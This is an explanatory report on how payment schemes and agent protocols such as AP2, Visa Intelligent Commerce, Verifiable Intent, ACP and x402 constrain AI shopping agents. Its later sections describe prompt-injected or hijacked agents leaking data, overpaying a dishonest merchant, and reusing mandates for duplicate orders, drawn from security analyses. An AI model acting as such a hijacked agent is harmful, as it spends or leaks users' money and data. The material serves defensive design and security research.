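At first, VRPs mainly moved money between a customer's own accounts. Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative* (2026) reports that a scheme for paying businesses and government launched on June 2, 2026. Yapily gives the example of an energy supplier that may take up to £100 per payment and £200 per month. If the supplier mistakenly collects a £95 bill twice, both payments are within the limits. A monthly limit of £100 would stop the second payment, but it would also block a legitimate payment if a late collection put two bills in the same month.

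A mandate with limits far above the expected bills gives little protection. Open Banking Limited's *cVRP Rulebook* (2025), a draft written before the scheme launched, therefore requires limits proportionate to the expected payments. The scheme's operator can treat a provider's setting them too high as a "Damaging Practice". Agent makers need a similar rule, since the easiest way to keep an agent from hitting its limits is to ask the user for very high ones.

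The draft also requires 48 hours' notice of a varying bill for an ongoing service, and a payee-name check whenever a biller changes its bank account. The name check addresses the changed account in Dana's case. The biller's payment provider must do it once, so thousands of customers don't each have to.

### E-mandates in India

India combines advance notice with a new check for large payments. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), issued on April 21, covers recurring payments by card, prepaid account and UPI, the country's instant payment system. A customer registers an e-mandate with an additional factor of authentication, such as a one-time code. The mandate has an expiry date and either a fixed amount or a variable amount that the customer can cap.

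At least 24 hours before each payment, the card issuer or bank must tell the customer who will be paid, how much and when. The customer can cancel that payment or the whole mandate. Payments above ₹15,000 need the additional factor each time, or above ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills. Dana's $1,840 is above both thresholds, so she would have to approve it herself.

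For smaller payments, a customer's silence after a notice counts as consent. This is reasonable for a familiar phone bill but works badly if the agent manages the customer's inbox, because the agent may file the notice before anyone reads it. The notice should go to a channel that the agent can't read or change.

Payments under an e-mandate aren't subject to any other limits the customer has set, so a low daily limit on a card wouldn't stop them. The rules also let an issuer transfer existing mandates to a replacement card, so payments to a merchant may continue even if the customer replaced the card to stop them.

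| | Fixed in advance | Checked at each payment | Notice to the payer | Withdrawal | Who bears an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPA Core direct debit | Biller | Little, by the payer's bank | Two weeks before, or as agreed | Cancel the mandate | Biller, after a refund |
| SEPA business direct debit | Biller and confirmed mandate details | Mandate details and any instructions from the payer | Before | Cancel and tell the bank | Payer, if the payment was authorized |
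| UK direct debit | Biller | Little, by the payer's bank | Normally 10 working days before a change | Through the bank | Bank refunds, then reclaims from a biller at fault |
| Merchant-started card payment | Merchant and card | Card status and fraud score | Depends on the merchant | Usually through the merchant | Depends on the chargeback |
| UK VRP | Payee's account, limits and expiry | All of these | After, sometimes also before | Through the bank or merchant | Bank refunds valid claims of unauthorized payments |
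| India's e-mandate | Merchant, expiry, amount or maximum | Extra authentication above the threshold | At least 24 hours before, and after | Through the issuer, with extra authentication | Depends on the rules for unauthorized payments |

Cancelling a bank mandate is usually easy, but it doesn't reverse past payments. *Direct Debit Information*, from the British phone company Ecotalk, tells customers they can cancel at any time by writing to their bank. Yapily's *Recurring Payments* (2026) warns that cancelling a mandate doesn't automatically refund earlier payments. Dana could likewise revoke her agent's permission in seconds and still spend months trying to recover $1,840.

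### How companies check their own payments

Companies have additional controls because their own staff can make mistakes or steal, much as an agent can misread a request or come under an attacker's control.

#### Positive pay

Positive pay protects a company against forged and altered checks. When the company issues checks, its accounting system sends the bank a list of their numbers and amounts, and often the payees. When someone presents a check, the bank compares it with the list. A criminal who changes a check from $1,840 to $8,840 can't change the list, so the amounts don't match. The bank then asks the company whether to pay. If nobody answers by a deadline, the bank follows a default chosen in advance. For an AI agent, the default should be not to pay.

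After the bank pays a check, it marks the number as used, so a second check with that number doesn't match either. But the method can't catch a check that the company wrote to pay a fake invoice, because that check is on the list.

#### Invoice matching

Before a company pays a supplier, its accounts payable staff or software compare the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice. If the company orders ten cartridges at $139 each but receives only eight, an invoice for all ten ($1,390) is $278 too high, so the company holds the payment. Many companies allow small differences in price so that a person doesn't have to review every rounding error.

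Matching is useful because different people write the three documents. The buyer writes the order, the warehouse records the delivery, and the supplier sends the invoice. If Dana's agent writes the order itself, much of this protection disappears. If her printer needs a TN-40 cartridge but the agent orders a TN-60, the delivery and invoice will both match the wrong order. The match would catch this error only if the order came from Dana or from her previous purchase.

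#### Dual control

Under dual control, one person prepares a payment and another approves it. An agent that asks Dana before paying already follows this pattern, but people often approve without checking. Having a second agent approve doesn't help much if it reads the same forged invoice.

Dual control is more useful for changes to the supplier records. A company might pay 200 invoices a month but change a supplier's bank details only twice. Someone has time to telephone the supplier both times, and every later payment can then be checked against a reliable account number. The agent may propose such a change but must never approve it.

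### Testing the two models on Dana's invoice

Suppose Dana's agent follows the direct debit model. It pays without asking and tells her about each payment, and she gets her money back if something is wrong. This works reasonably well if the agent pays Acme twice, because she notices two payments of $1,840 and asks for one back, and Acme is a real company that wants to keep her as a customer.

The changed account is much worse. A notice that reads "$1,840 paid to Acme" looks correct, so Dana may learn of the theft only when the real Acme complains that it hasn't been paid. By then the criminal has probably moved the money. With a direct debit, her bank could refund her and recover the money from the biller, but after an ordinary transfer to a criminal, it has no comparable party to recover the money from.

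Under the positive pay model, Dana's software sends the bank a record before the agent acts, for one payment of $1,840 to account 000123456789 for invoice A-2217. When the agent tries to pay the account on the forged invoice, the bank finds that the account numbers differ and holds the payment. It also stops the second payment because the record for A-2217 has already been used, even if the agent lost the confirmation that the first payment succeeded.

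Positive pay is the closer model for payments that the user can't easily recover, but only if the record reaches the bank by a separate route and its account number comes from the supplier records. The amount is harder to protect because it normally comes from the invoice. An inflated invoice would pass unless the software also compared it with a purchase order or contract.

Neither model would stop the agent from buying the wrong toner, because the price is within the limit. Refunds are the better protection here, since the shop will probably take the cartridge back.

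For a regular supplier, a VRP-style mandate can do nearly as well with less work, because Dana's software doesn't have to send a record for each invoice. If she restricts the mandate to Acme's real account and sets limits of $2,000 per payment and $2,000 per calendar month, the bank will block a payment to the changed account and a second $1,840 payment in the same month. But the mandate would still allow payment of a false bill for $1,990, or a duplicate payment the next month.

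Whether to check a payment or rely on refunds also depends on cost. Suppose a positive pay check costs 50 cents per payment, including false alarms. At the earlier error rate of 0.5%, the expected loss on Acme's invoice is $9.20, so the check is clearly worthwhile. For a $20 purchase at the same error rate, where the shop refunds nine mistakes out of ten, the expected loss is one cent, so Dana should let the agent buy without a check and return the occasional mistake.

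### Where the comparison breaks down

Bank mandates work best with known payees. A direct debit names a biller and a VRP fixes an account, but an agent looking for the cheapest toner may choose a shop that Dana has never used. A list of approved shops would keep the agent away from dishonest sellers, and also from most of the bargains she wants it to find. (Signed agent mandates, which the next section describes, try to record conditions for such purchases.)

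The new British scheme has not solved this problem either. The scheme's first phase is limited to payees such as utilities, regulated financial firms, government and registered charities, according to Yapily. Online shopping is expected to follow around the middle of 2027, once the industry has agreed on purchase protection and new legislation is in place. Yapily, which sells these payments, argues that they will be the foundation for payments by AI agents, which is plausible for recurring bills but less so for open-ended shopping.

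Refunds also restore only money, so they don't help if Dana's agent emails a confidential price list to a competitor. Of the two models, only positive pay helps with messages and disclosures. Her software could check each email against a list of approved recipients and files before sending it.

The last difference is that payment schemes can discipline their members. Under the draft British rulebook, payment providers must investigate billers before accepting them, and their contracts must make billers liable for money they weren't owed. The operator can suspend a biller for reaching both 50 disputes and a 5% dispute rate in a month, or for repeated duplicate payments. An agent's maker may have no such contract with Dana's bank, and there may be no operator who can stop the agent from paying. A developer who copies the direct debit model has to find someone willing to fund the refunds, and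 until then should check each payment before it is made.

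## How the Agent Payments Protocol proves a purchase was authorized

If Dana's agent buys toner from a shop her bank has never dealt with, the shop and its payment companies need evidence that she allowed the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies that evidence as signed mandates, which they check before taking her money. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. According to AP2's home page, two of the Alliance's working groups, one on authentication and one on payments, will continue developing the standard.

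The current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026, but many descriptions still use the terms of the first version. For example, *Agent Payments Protocol* (Mehrotra, 2025), a launch announcement from PayPal, describes a "cart mandate" for purchases that the user approves on the spot and an "intent mandate" for purchases that the agent makes later. Version 0.2 instead has a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, each of which can be open or closed. The first version also had a "payment mandate", but its purpose has changed. It mainly let card issuers know that an agent was involved, and now it authorizes the payment.

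### The roles and the trusted surface

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase.
- The merchant provides the checkout, which is the final list of items and prices, and fulfills the order.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for a particular purchase.
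- The merchant payment processor collects the money for the merchant.
- The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate.

One company can fill several roles. For instance, a shopping app could contain both the agent and the trusted surface, as long as the two are separate programs.

In AP2, a role is "agentic" if a language model handles its communication or any of its processing. The merchant, the processor and the credential provider may be agentic, but the trusted surface must not be, because a hijacked model running the approval screen could show Dana one limit and have her sign another. Any display that the agent controls carries the same risk. In every role, ordinary code has to do the checking, even if a model handles the communication.

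According to the specification, normal web security is enough when Dana approves the final cart herself on a trusted surface that deals directly with the shop's ordinary software, so AP2 adds little in that case. The protocol is more useful when she gives her agent a task and isn't there to approve the cart.

### Open and closed mandates

The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy certain items. The payment mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the processor that the agent may pay for them. *AP2 mandates*, part of the documentation for UCP, a companion shopping standard, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

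A closed mandate authorizes one exact purchase, while an open mandate contains conditions that a later purchase must meet. If Dana is present, she approves the closed mandates directly. If she is absent, she approves open mandates beforehand, and the agent signs closed ones when it finds a purchase that meets the conditions. The companies that check the purchase receive the closed mandates, along with the open ones if Dana was absent.

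### Dana's toner order

Suppose Dana asks for toner and then goes into a meeting. Her agent looks up her last order, a TN-40 cartridge from a shop called Office Shop, and drafts two open mandates. The first contains conditions on what the agent may buy and where:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [{"id": "shop-17", "name": "Office Shop"}]
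    },
    {
      "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [{
        "quantity": 1,
        "id": "toner",
        "acceptable_items": [
          {"id": "TN-40", "title": "TN-40 toner cartridge"}
        ]
      }]
    }
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": "(the agent's public key)"},
  "exp": 1796688000
}
```

The second contains conditions on the payment:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
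  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 15000},
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{"id": "shop-17", "name": "Office Shop"}]
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "(hash of the open checkout mandate)"
    }
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": "(the agent's public key)"},
  "exp": 1796688000
}
```

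The `vct` field identifies the type and version of the mandate, and `max` is Dana's $150 limit in cents. Both mandates expire at the end of December 7, because the specification recommends keeping mandates valid only as long as the agent needs to finish the job. Other conditions can restrict the payment method or date, or allow repeated purchases within a total budget.

The purchase then goes as follows:

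1. The trusted surface shows Dana the conditions. She approves them with a fingerprint, and the surface has both open mandates signed. She can now leave.
2. The agent puts one TN-40 in its cart at Office Shop. The shop signs the checkout, which lists the cartridge at $129 including delivery.
3. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this purchase and signs both with its own private key.
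4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to Dana's credential provider. If they pass its checks, the provider returns a payment token, a stand-in for her card details that works only for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the open and closed checkout mandates to the shop. If they pass the shop's checks, the shop asks its processor to collect the $129.
6. The processor checks the token and takes the payment. The processor and the shop then issue signed receipts.

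Hashes and the agent's key tie these documents together, so that nobody can swap one of them for another:

| Link | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The open payment mandate contains a hash of the open checkout mandate | Spending the toner money on a different shopping task |
| Each closed mandate contains a hash of its open mandate | Substituting looser conditions |
| Both closed mandates contain the same hash of the shop's signed checkout | Paying for a different cart |
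| Each open mandate contains the agent's public key | Use of a copied mandate by a thief, who lacks the agent's private key |

If the shop raised the price to $149 after signing the checkout, the new checkout would have a different hash, and the closed mandates would no longer match it. The agent could sign new ones, because $149 is still within Dana's limit.

### Who checks what

| Who | Receives | Checks |
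|---|---|---|
| Shop | Open and closed checkout mandates | The signatures, the hash of its latest checkout, and Dana's conditions on items and merchants |
| Credential provider, and sometimes the card network | Open and closed payment mandates | The signatures and Dana's conditions on the payment |
| Processor | Payment token | That the token is valid for this checkout |

The item check rejects a cart with a TN-60 instead of a TN-40, or one with the right cartridge plus a warranty that Dana didn't ask for. The checking software also treats any condition it doesn't recognize as a failure, as OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests does with unknown fields.

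Splitting the mandates limits what each company learns. The agent can also hide parts of a mandate by showing only their hashes. If Dana had approved three shops, the agent would reveal only the one it was buying from.

AP2 lets companies do checks for one another, so a shop may leave all of its checks to its payment processor. This is practical for a small shop, but the purchase then gets fewer independent checks than the table shows.

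When a check fails, the company must return a receipt with an error code. Some errors end the attempt. Others, such as when the shop can't evaluate a condition, let the agent ask Dana to approve the exact purchase. A shop can also require this approval if her request doesn't name a specific product.

For a successful purchase, the shop's receipt records who issued it and when, the order number, and a hash of the closed checkout mandate. The payment receipt does the same for the payment mandate and adds the payment ID. The receipts and mandates together can serve as evidence in a dispute. They show what the agent ordered and that the payment succeeded, but not whether the cartridge arrived or fits.

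### Cents or dollars

The specification defines `max` in `payment.amount_range` as an integer in the currency's smallest unit, so $150 is 15000. But the example under this definition has a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which look like dollar amounts. A longer example in the same documentation sets a maximum of 20000 for a $199 pair of sneakers, so cents must be the intended unit.

This can lead to the same errors as the differing units of card limits. A developer who copies the short example and enters 150.00 sets a limit of $1.50, and a credential provider that relied on the same example would read Dana's 15000 as $15,000.

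The budget condition is even less clear because its maximum has no stated unit. The example is 1000.00, but payment amounts are in cents. Until the FIDO Alliance corrects this, companies that exchange mandates should agree on the unit beforehand.

### What "verifiable intent" verifies

One of AP2's principles, "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", is overstated because the agent infers what Dana wants before anyone verifies anything. The agent interprets her sentence, writes the mandates and passes them to the trusted surface. Interpretation is outside the specification's scope, and the mandates have no field for her original words. The shop and the credential provider can therefore compare the purchase only with the agent's version of what she said.

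Suppose the agent writes TN-60 in the open checkout mandate by mistake. Dana has one chance to notice, on the trusted surface. If she approves the mandate, the later checks will enforce it, and she will get a cartridge that doesn't fit her printer.

AP2 addresses this by requiring the agent to tell the user its interpretation of the request, which the user must approve before leaving. This helps, and a short list of toner conditions is easier to judge than the computer commands that Anthropic's testers were bad at stopping. But AP2's proof of intent still depends on how carefully Dana reads one screen.

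The specification also makes the trusted surface responsible for displaying the contents of the mandates the user is signing. In its sample request to a digital wallet, the agent sends one object with the merchant's name, the amount and a table of items to display, and another with the mandates to sign. A wallet that displayed the first object without comparing it with the second would fail to meet the requirement. A hijacked agent could then put a harmless purchase in the first object and a different one in the second. A safer wallet would generate its display from the mandates themselves.

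AP2 allows two ways to sign. The trusted surface can sign with a credential that an outside issuer, such as a bank, has given Dana. Or the company that provides the agent can sign with its own key after its app has recorded her approval. The second way is easier to set up because she needs no credential. But the signature then proves only that the company vouches for her consent, and every shop and credential provider has to decide whether to trust that company.

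#### Limiting a bad choice

AP2 relies on conditions instead of a well-behaved agent because its designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection with today's agents. They therefore treat every agent and language model as a potential attacker. The shop and the credential provider apply Dana's conditions in ordinary code, which text planted on a product page can't change.

Such text can still persuade the agent to choose a bad product. The specification acknowledges this risk, and the protocol is designed to limit the damage. With one cartridge, one shop and a $150 ceiling, the worst a single order can do is charge Dana $150 for something worth $129. If she had approved five cartridges and ten shops so the agent could look for a bargain, a hijacked agent could choose the worst cartridge from the worst shop, and the order would still pass.

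Users also have no simple way to specify "any toner that fits my printer" in the conditions. The agent has to list acceptable products by their identification numbers, which may differ between shops. Developers can define new types of condition, but a shop that doesn't recognize a new type must reject the mandate. AP2 therefore suits repeat purchases better than open-ended shopping, even though that is where a bank mandate leaves the biggest gap.

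AP2 is also a poor fit for Dana's invoice at present. The project's overview lists cards as the supported payment method and bank transfers as a future addition. A mandate includes the payee's identification number, name and sometimes website, but no bank account number. If the mandate allows payment only to the identification number for Acme in Dana's supplier records, a payment to a criminal with a different number will fail. But if the agent takes the payee from the forged invoice and Dana approves it, AP2 will produce valid proof that she authorized a payment to the criminal.

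### Using one mandate twice

Dana's open mandates have to stay valid after a failed attempt, because a shop may reject an order and the agent may need to try again. A hijacked agent could exploit this by signing closed mandates for one TN-40 at 10:00 and for another at 10:01. Each order contains one approved cartridge and costs less than $150, so each meets the conditions by itself.

AP2's main rule against reusing an open mandate applies to the agent, which must not use the mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Credential providers, networks and processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, which in a technical standard means that rejecting them is optional.

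This is a strange place to put the rule, because the protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker. The designers therefore divide the agent in two. The language model can request a signature, but ordinary code controls the agent's key and determines whether to sign. The code also keeps the receipts where the model can't alter them. Even if a malicious web page manipulated the model, the code would not sign a second order.

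The arrangement works if the agent's maker built it properly, but a shop or credential provider can't tell from a mandate whether the maker did. The specification also assigns the rule to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, meaning the language model. This is probably a mistake, since the specification elsewhere suggests having deterministic code check each mandate before signing.

A credential provider can protect Dana by recording each open mandate it has accepted and refusing to release a second token unless her conditions allow repeat purchases. This is harder if her agent uses two providers, because neither has the other's records. That may be why the designers made rejection optional.

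If the agent follows the rule, a lost confirmation won't lead to a second order, because the agent has no receipt showing a rejection. But AP2 doesn't link new mandates to old ones, so if Dana forgets the order and approves another, she gets a second cartridge.

### Published security analyses

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2. They rated eight as high in at least one of the five ways they expect companies to set up the protocol. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight.

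One demonstration shows how a purchase can have valid signatures and still not match what the user intended. A user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A dishonest merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and a weakened safety check in the agent lets this through. The agent drafts an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who gets paid. The user relies on the merchant's explanation and approves the mandate, and the merchant charges $80.

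Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface reject any ceiling above the user's limit and point out any missing restriction on the payee. This would stop the attack only if the surface gets the $50 limit directly from the user. If the limit comes from the agent, the surface will be comparing one of the agent's claims with another.

The other high-rated threats mostly involve parts of the system that AP2 leaves to its implementers, such as how an agent finds a merchant, how agents and merchants share tools, and how a payment platform keeps its customers' data separate. The ratings are judgments about future deployments, not measurements of real attacks, but they seem reproducible. Eight outside raters scored the features of a sample of the threats. The researchers calculated severity levels from those scores, and these matched their own in 111 of 120 ratings.

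Aviv and colleagues also summarize two studies of the first version of the protocol. In one, malicious product content caused an agent to change its rankings and leak user data. In the other, an attacker could reuse a mandate or attach it to a different transaction. Version 0.2 added defenses against reuse, but a shopping agent still has to read product pages written by strangers, which may contain malicious content.

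*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in the protocol itself. It models AP2 and three other protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of permitted steps that break a stated rule, and identifies ten previously undocumented problems in AP2. Across the four protocols, many of the problems arise when each step is valid by itself but nothing ensures that all the steps concern the same purchase.

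Two of the AP2 problems also appear in its programming library. If the program using the library doesn't supply the expected hash, the library can approve a payment mandate without confirming that it belongs to the final checkout. The library may also treat two different merchants as the same if their identification numbers are blank. The specification requires these numbers, but its short examples of allowed merchants leave them out.

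Jiang and colleagues did not demonstrate these problems in live payment systems, which may have additional checks. For each problem, they found a small change that removed it from their model. A developer who uses the library can close both gaps now by always supplying the hash of the final checkout and rejecting any merchant without an identification number.

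## How other payment networks record what the user allowed

AP2 lets a shop compare an order with conditions that Dana approved. Most other payment schemes for agents verify less. Some identify the agent and others establish that a payment may go ahead, but few carry a record of what the user wanted. (They aren't all rivals, and one purchase may use several.)

### Visa's agent signatures and purchase instructions

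Shops block many automated visitors, and a shopping agent can look much like the ones they block. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) lets a shop recognize agents that Visa has approved. The agent signs its web request, and the shop verifies the signature with the agent's public key, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains.

According to *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*, by the stablecoin payments company Eco, the signature typically covers the request's method, web address and some headers, along with the time and a validity window. A tag marks the request as browsing or paying. The company that operates the agent holds the private key, and Visa vets that company before listing its public key in a directory. A shop can leave verification to its payment processor or to a web security company such as Cloudflare. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and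 Allen, describes how Mastercard's agents use the same method to identify themselves.

Dana doesn't sign anything in TAP. The "paying" tag is supposed to mean that she has authorized the payment, but the shop has to trust the operator on that. If her agent orders the wrong cartridge, the shop can still verify through TAP that a registered agent is ordering that cartridge.

A separate product, Visa Intelligent Commerce, handles Dana's conditions. She approves an instruction with a passkey, a private key on her device that she unlocks with, for example, a fingerprint. When the agent requests payment credentials for a particular shop and amount, Visa compares the request with her instruction. When the shop tries to collect the money, Visa compares the charge with the credentials request. If the shop raises the price after the agent gets the credentials, the charge should fail the second comparison.

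The first comparison can check an action only against what the instruction contains. Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent*, which documents a pilot, requires a maximum amount, an expiry time and a description. The preferred merchant, the quantity and the user's prompt are optional. In its sample request, the maximum is $10,000, the merchant's name is blank, and the prompt is "Authorize payment to Best Buy". Software that checked only the structured fields would allow a payment of up to $10,000 to any shop. The prompt field is still a good idea because it records the user's own words, which AP2's mandates have no place for.

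Visa also needs a way to match the merchant's identifier in the instruction with the one in the merchant's payment message. If the two systems identify Office Shop differently, a correct payment may appear not to match the instruction.

PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* reports that the user's limits are loaded into VisaNet, Visa's payment network. Visa can therefore apply the limits without sending them to the user's card issuer. Issuers don't routinely receive information about what a customer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

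### Mastercard's tokens and Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent its own token to use in place of the card number. According to Eco, the cardholder enrolls the agent through the bank's app, and the bank requests the token from Mastercard. The cardholder can set a spending limit, merchant categories and an expiry date, which Mastercard's network checks before approving a payment. Legal Context Protocol's *Mastercard Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent* explains that the token travels with a changing verification code in the ordinary card fields, so the shop doesn't have to change its software.

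These limits resemble those on a virtual card. Dana's bank may know them because she enrolled the agent there, but the limits would still allow a $139 cartridge for the wrong printer.

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, records more. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification at version 0.1, builds a chain of signed records. If Dana isn't there to approve the final cart, the chain has these parts:

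| Record | Signer | Main contents | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Credential provider, such as Dana's bank | Her email, the card's last four digits, her device's public key | About a year |
| Intent | Dana's device | Conditions on the purchase and payment, the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Payment | Agent | Final payment details, for the payment network | About 5 minutes |
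| Checkout | Agent | Final cart, for the shop | About 5 minutes |

As in AP2, keys and a shared hash of the cart link the records. If Dana is present, her device signs the final cart and payment, and the agent only passes them on.

Verifiable Intent requires a signature from the user's device, while AP2 also lets the agent's company sign after recording her approval. With Verifiable Intent, a shop therefore doesn't have to trust the company's claim that she agreed, but it still can't know whether she read the conditions or whether the screen displayed them accurately.

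The conditions can cover merchants, items, payees, amounts, budgets and repeat payments. Software can enforce a limit on the amount or payee, but Mastercard treats the product's name, brand, color and size as background information. If the record describes Dana's toner only in words, nothing will automatically reject the wrong cartridge. If the list of allowed items included an exact product number, the shop could check the cartridge against it.

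According to a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, such conditions also fail to tie an action to the state of the world when it happens. For example, if a colleague reordered the toner an hour after Dana signed, her agent's order would still meet every condition but be unwanted.

Verifiable Intent is designed so that issuers, networks and shops can all check it, but issuers may not receive it yet. When Mastercard announced the specification in March 2026, the company still planned to build it into Agent Pay "in the coming months", according to Fintech News Singapore.

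### The Agentic Commerce Protocol's payment token

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) limits what a shop can charge. Suppose Dana uses ChatGPT to buy a TN-40 cartridge for $129. OpenAI sends her card details to the shop's payment provider with an "allowance", whose fields come from Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*:

```json
{
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 12900,
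  "currency": "usd",
  "checkout_session_id": "cs_4812",
  "merchant_id": "office_shop",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-07T23:59:59Z"
}
```

The payment provider stores the card and returns a token. OpenAI passes the token to the shop, which uses it to collect the money. The provider should refuse a charge above $129, a charge from another shop, or a second use of the token.

Dana doesn't sign anything in this exchange. Even the AI company's signature is optional in the general specification, although *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the version from the payment company Checkout.com, requires an HMAC. This is a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret shared with the recipient. It lets Checkout.com confirm who sent the allowance, but it's weak evidence for an outsider because Checkout.com has the same secret and could have computed the code itself.

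The allowance also doesn't specify the product. It refers to the checkout by an ID, not by a hash of the cart, so replacing the TN-40 with a TN-60 at the same price wouldn't invalidate the token. OpenAI or the shop would have to catch the change some other way.

According to Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, shops process these payments like any other digital transaction, so the limits in the allowance stay with the payment provider and the issuer receives only a card charge. Worldpay's version also doesn't support 3-D Secure, the system through which an issuer can ask a cardholder to authenticate an online purchase, so the issuer can't use it to ask Dana.

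### x402 and payments for web requests

x402 is for purchases such as a cent's worth of data, where there may be no shopping cart. It takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent requests a page, and the server replies with a price and an address to pay. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached. As Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference* explains, the server passes it to a facilitator, a service that checks the payment and then settles it on a blockchain.

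For a common type of stablecoin payment, Circle lists six signed fields: the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the start and end of the validity period, and a nonce. Under x402's *Exact Scheme*, the facilitator's checks include the signature, the payer's balance, the amount, the time, and whether the nonce has already been used. The facilitator also simulates the transfer to make sure it would succeed.

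These checks are good at establishing that a payment will work, but the signature doesn't show what the money was for, because the six fields include neither the item nor the web address. The documentation for Avalanche, a blockchain, says that x402's signed authorization "proves user consent". That goes too far, because if the agent can use the wallet's key without asking the user, the signature proves only that the agent could spend the money.

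There is no card issuer to receive Dana's conditions, so they have to be in the wallet, for example as limits on a session key. As with transaction signing, the nonce doesn't stop an agent from signing a second payment if it gets no reply to the first.

Other schemes use the same web code. One is the Machine Payments Protocol, which also lets software pay for web requests. Visa's developer tools include guidance for it.

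### A shared record of what the user allowed

A signature can prove that Dana set a monthly budget, but not how much of it is left. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. After three purchases of $70 each, a fourth for $100 would exceed the budget by $10, but a shop that knows only about its own sale has no reason to refuse it.

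EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card standards, announced a draft framework on September 1, 2026 (EMVCo, 2026). Its "Intent Services" would let companies in a payment register, look up and update what a consumer authorized before, during and after a purchase. The services are meant for recurring purchases, budgets and events after the sale, and would complement signed records such as Verifiable Intent.

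A service like this could also stop two credential providers from accepting the same mandate, which AP2 might allow. It would have to reserve money before each purchase, or two agents could still each spend the last $90 at the same time. It would also create a sensitive record of what people have told their agents to buy, so it matters a great deal who can access it.

Public comments closed on September 30, and no company has to adopt the proposal. EMVCo may later add ways to identify an agent and to mark a card payment as coming from one.

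The FIDO Alliance is working on the signed records themselves, and has received both AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how companies communicate a user's consent and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. The Alliance aims to keep schemes from representing the same condition in incompatible ways, as they already do. Dana's $150 limit is written as 15000 in ACP, 150.00 in the Visa pilot, and 150000000 in an x402 payment in USDC. ACP identifies a shop by an identification number, the Visa pilot by an optional name, and x402 by a wallet address.

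China's large technology companies avoid some of this by keeping the whole purchase in one place. Alibaba, for example, is connecting its Qwen assistant to its Taobao marketplace and to Alipay, according to Mastercard's *Encoding trust*. One group of companies could then compare the request, the cart and the payment without exchanging proofs with outsiders. Users would have to trust that group's own records, and the arrangement wouldn't help an agent that shops elsewhere. (Mastercard sells a competing approach.)

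### How much people use these schemes

Most of the news about agent payments concerns partners and plans. TAP had twelve launch partners in October 2025, including Stripe, Shopify and Microsoft, but that isn't evidence that anyone has used it to buy anything. *Encoding trust*, from May 2026, cites forecasts of $3–5 trillion in agent-assisted consumer spending by 2030. It reports that agents account for about 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value, so the average agent purchase is worth about half as much as the average online purchase. Mastercard also writes that a person still gives final approval for most agent purchases, so purchases without it must be even rarer.

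Sataua reports that in September 2026 Mastercard launched a virtual card that agents can use without asking before each purchase, while Visa described Intelligent Commerce as still being deployed. A developer's post, *Visa Launches AI Agent Developer SDK for Payments*, reports hundreds of completed agent payments through Visa.

Launching a payment feature doesn't mean that people will adopt it. OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025 but had scaled it back by March 2026, after merchants complained that too few users completed a purchase. ACP still exists, and other companies can use it.

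Surveys suggest that few people want an agent to buy things without their final approval. In a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries by the consulting firm Accenture, cited by Mastercard, only 9% were open to an agent that buys independently within limits they set. That is close to the 7% among American and British fashion shoppers. In PYMNTS's own research, 37% of consumers would let an agent authorize payments and 56% would let one search and compare products. The wording probably explains much of the gap between 9% and 37%, since "authorize payments" doesn't necessarily mean paying without asking. People may also behave differently once an agent has bought their groceries correctly for a few months.

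### What each scheme would do for Dana

If Acme accepts only bank transfers, Dana can't use any of the card schemes to pay the $1,840 invoice. If Acme took cards, a limit on who can be paid could stop a payment to a criminal, provided the payee's identifier came from Dana's supplier records. With x402, a payment to an address on a forged invoice would pass every check.

Single-use tokens and nonces prevent someone from reusing one permission, but they don't prevent an agent from obtaining a second one. A shared record like EMVCo's could stop the second payment if it tracked the invoice number or the number of payments allowed. Verifiable Intent is the most likely to catch the wrong toner, but only if Dana's signed conditions identify the right cartridge exactly.

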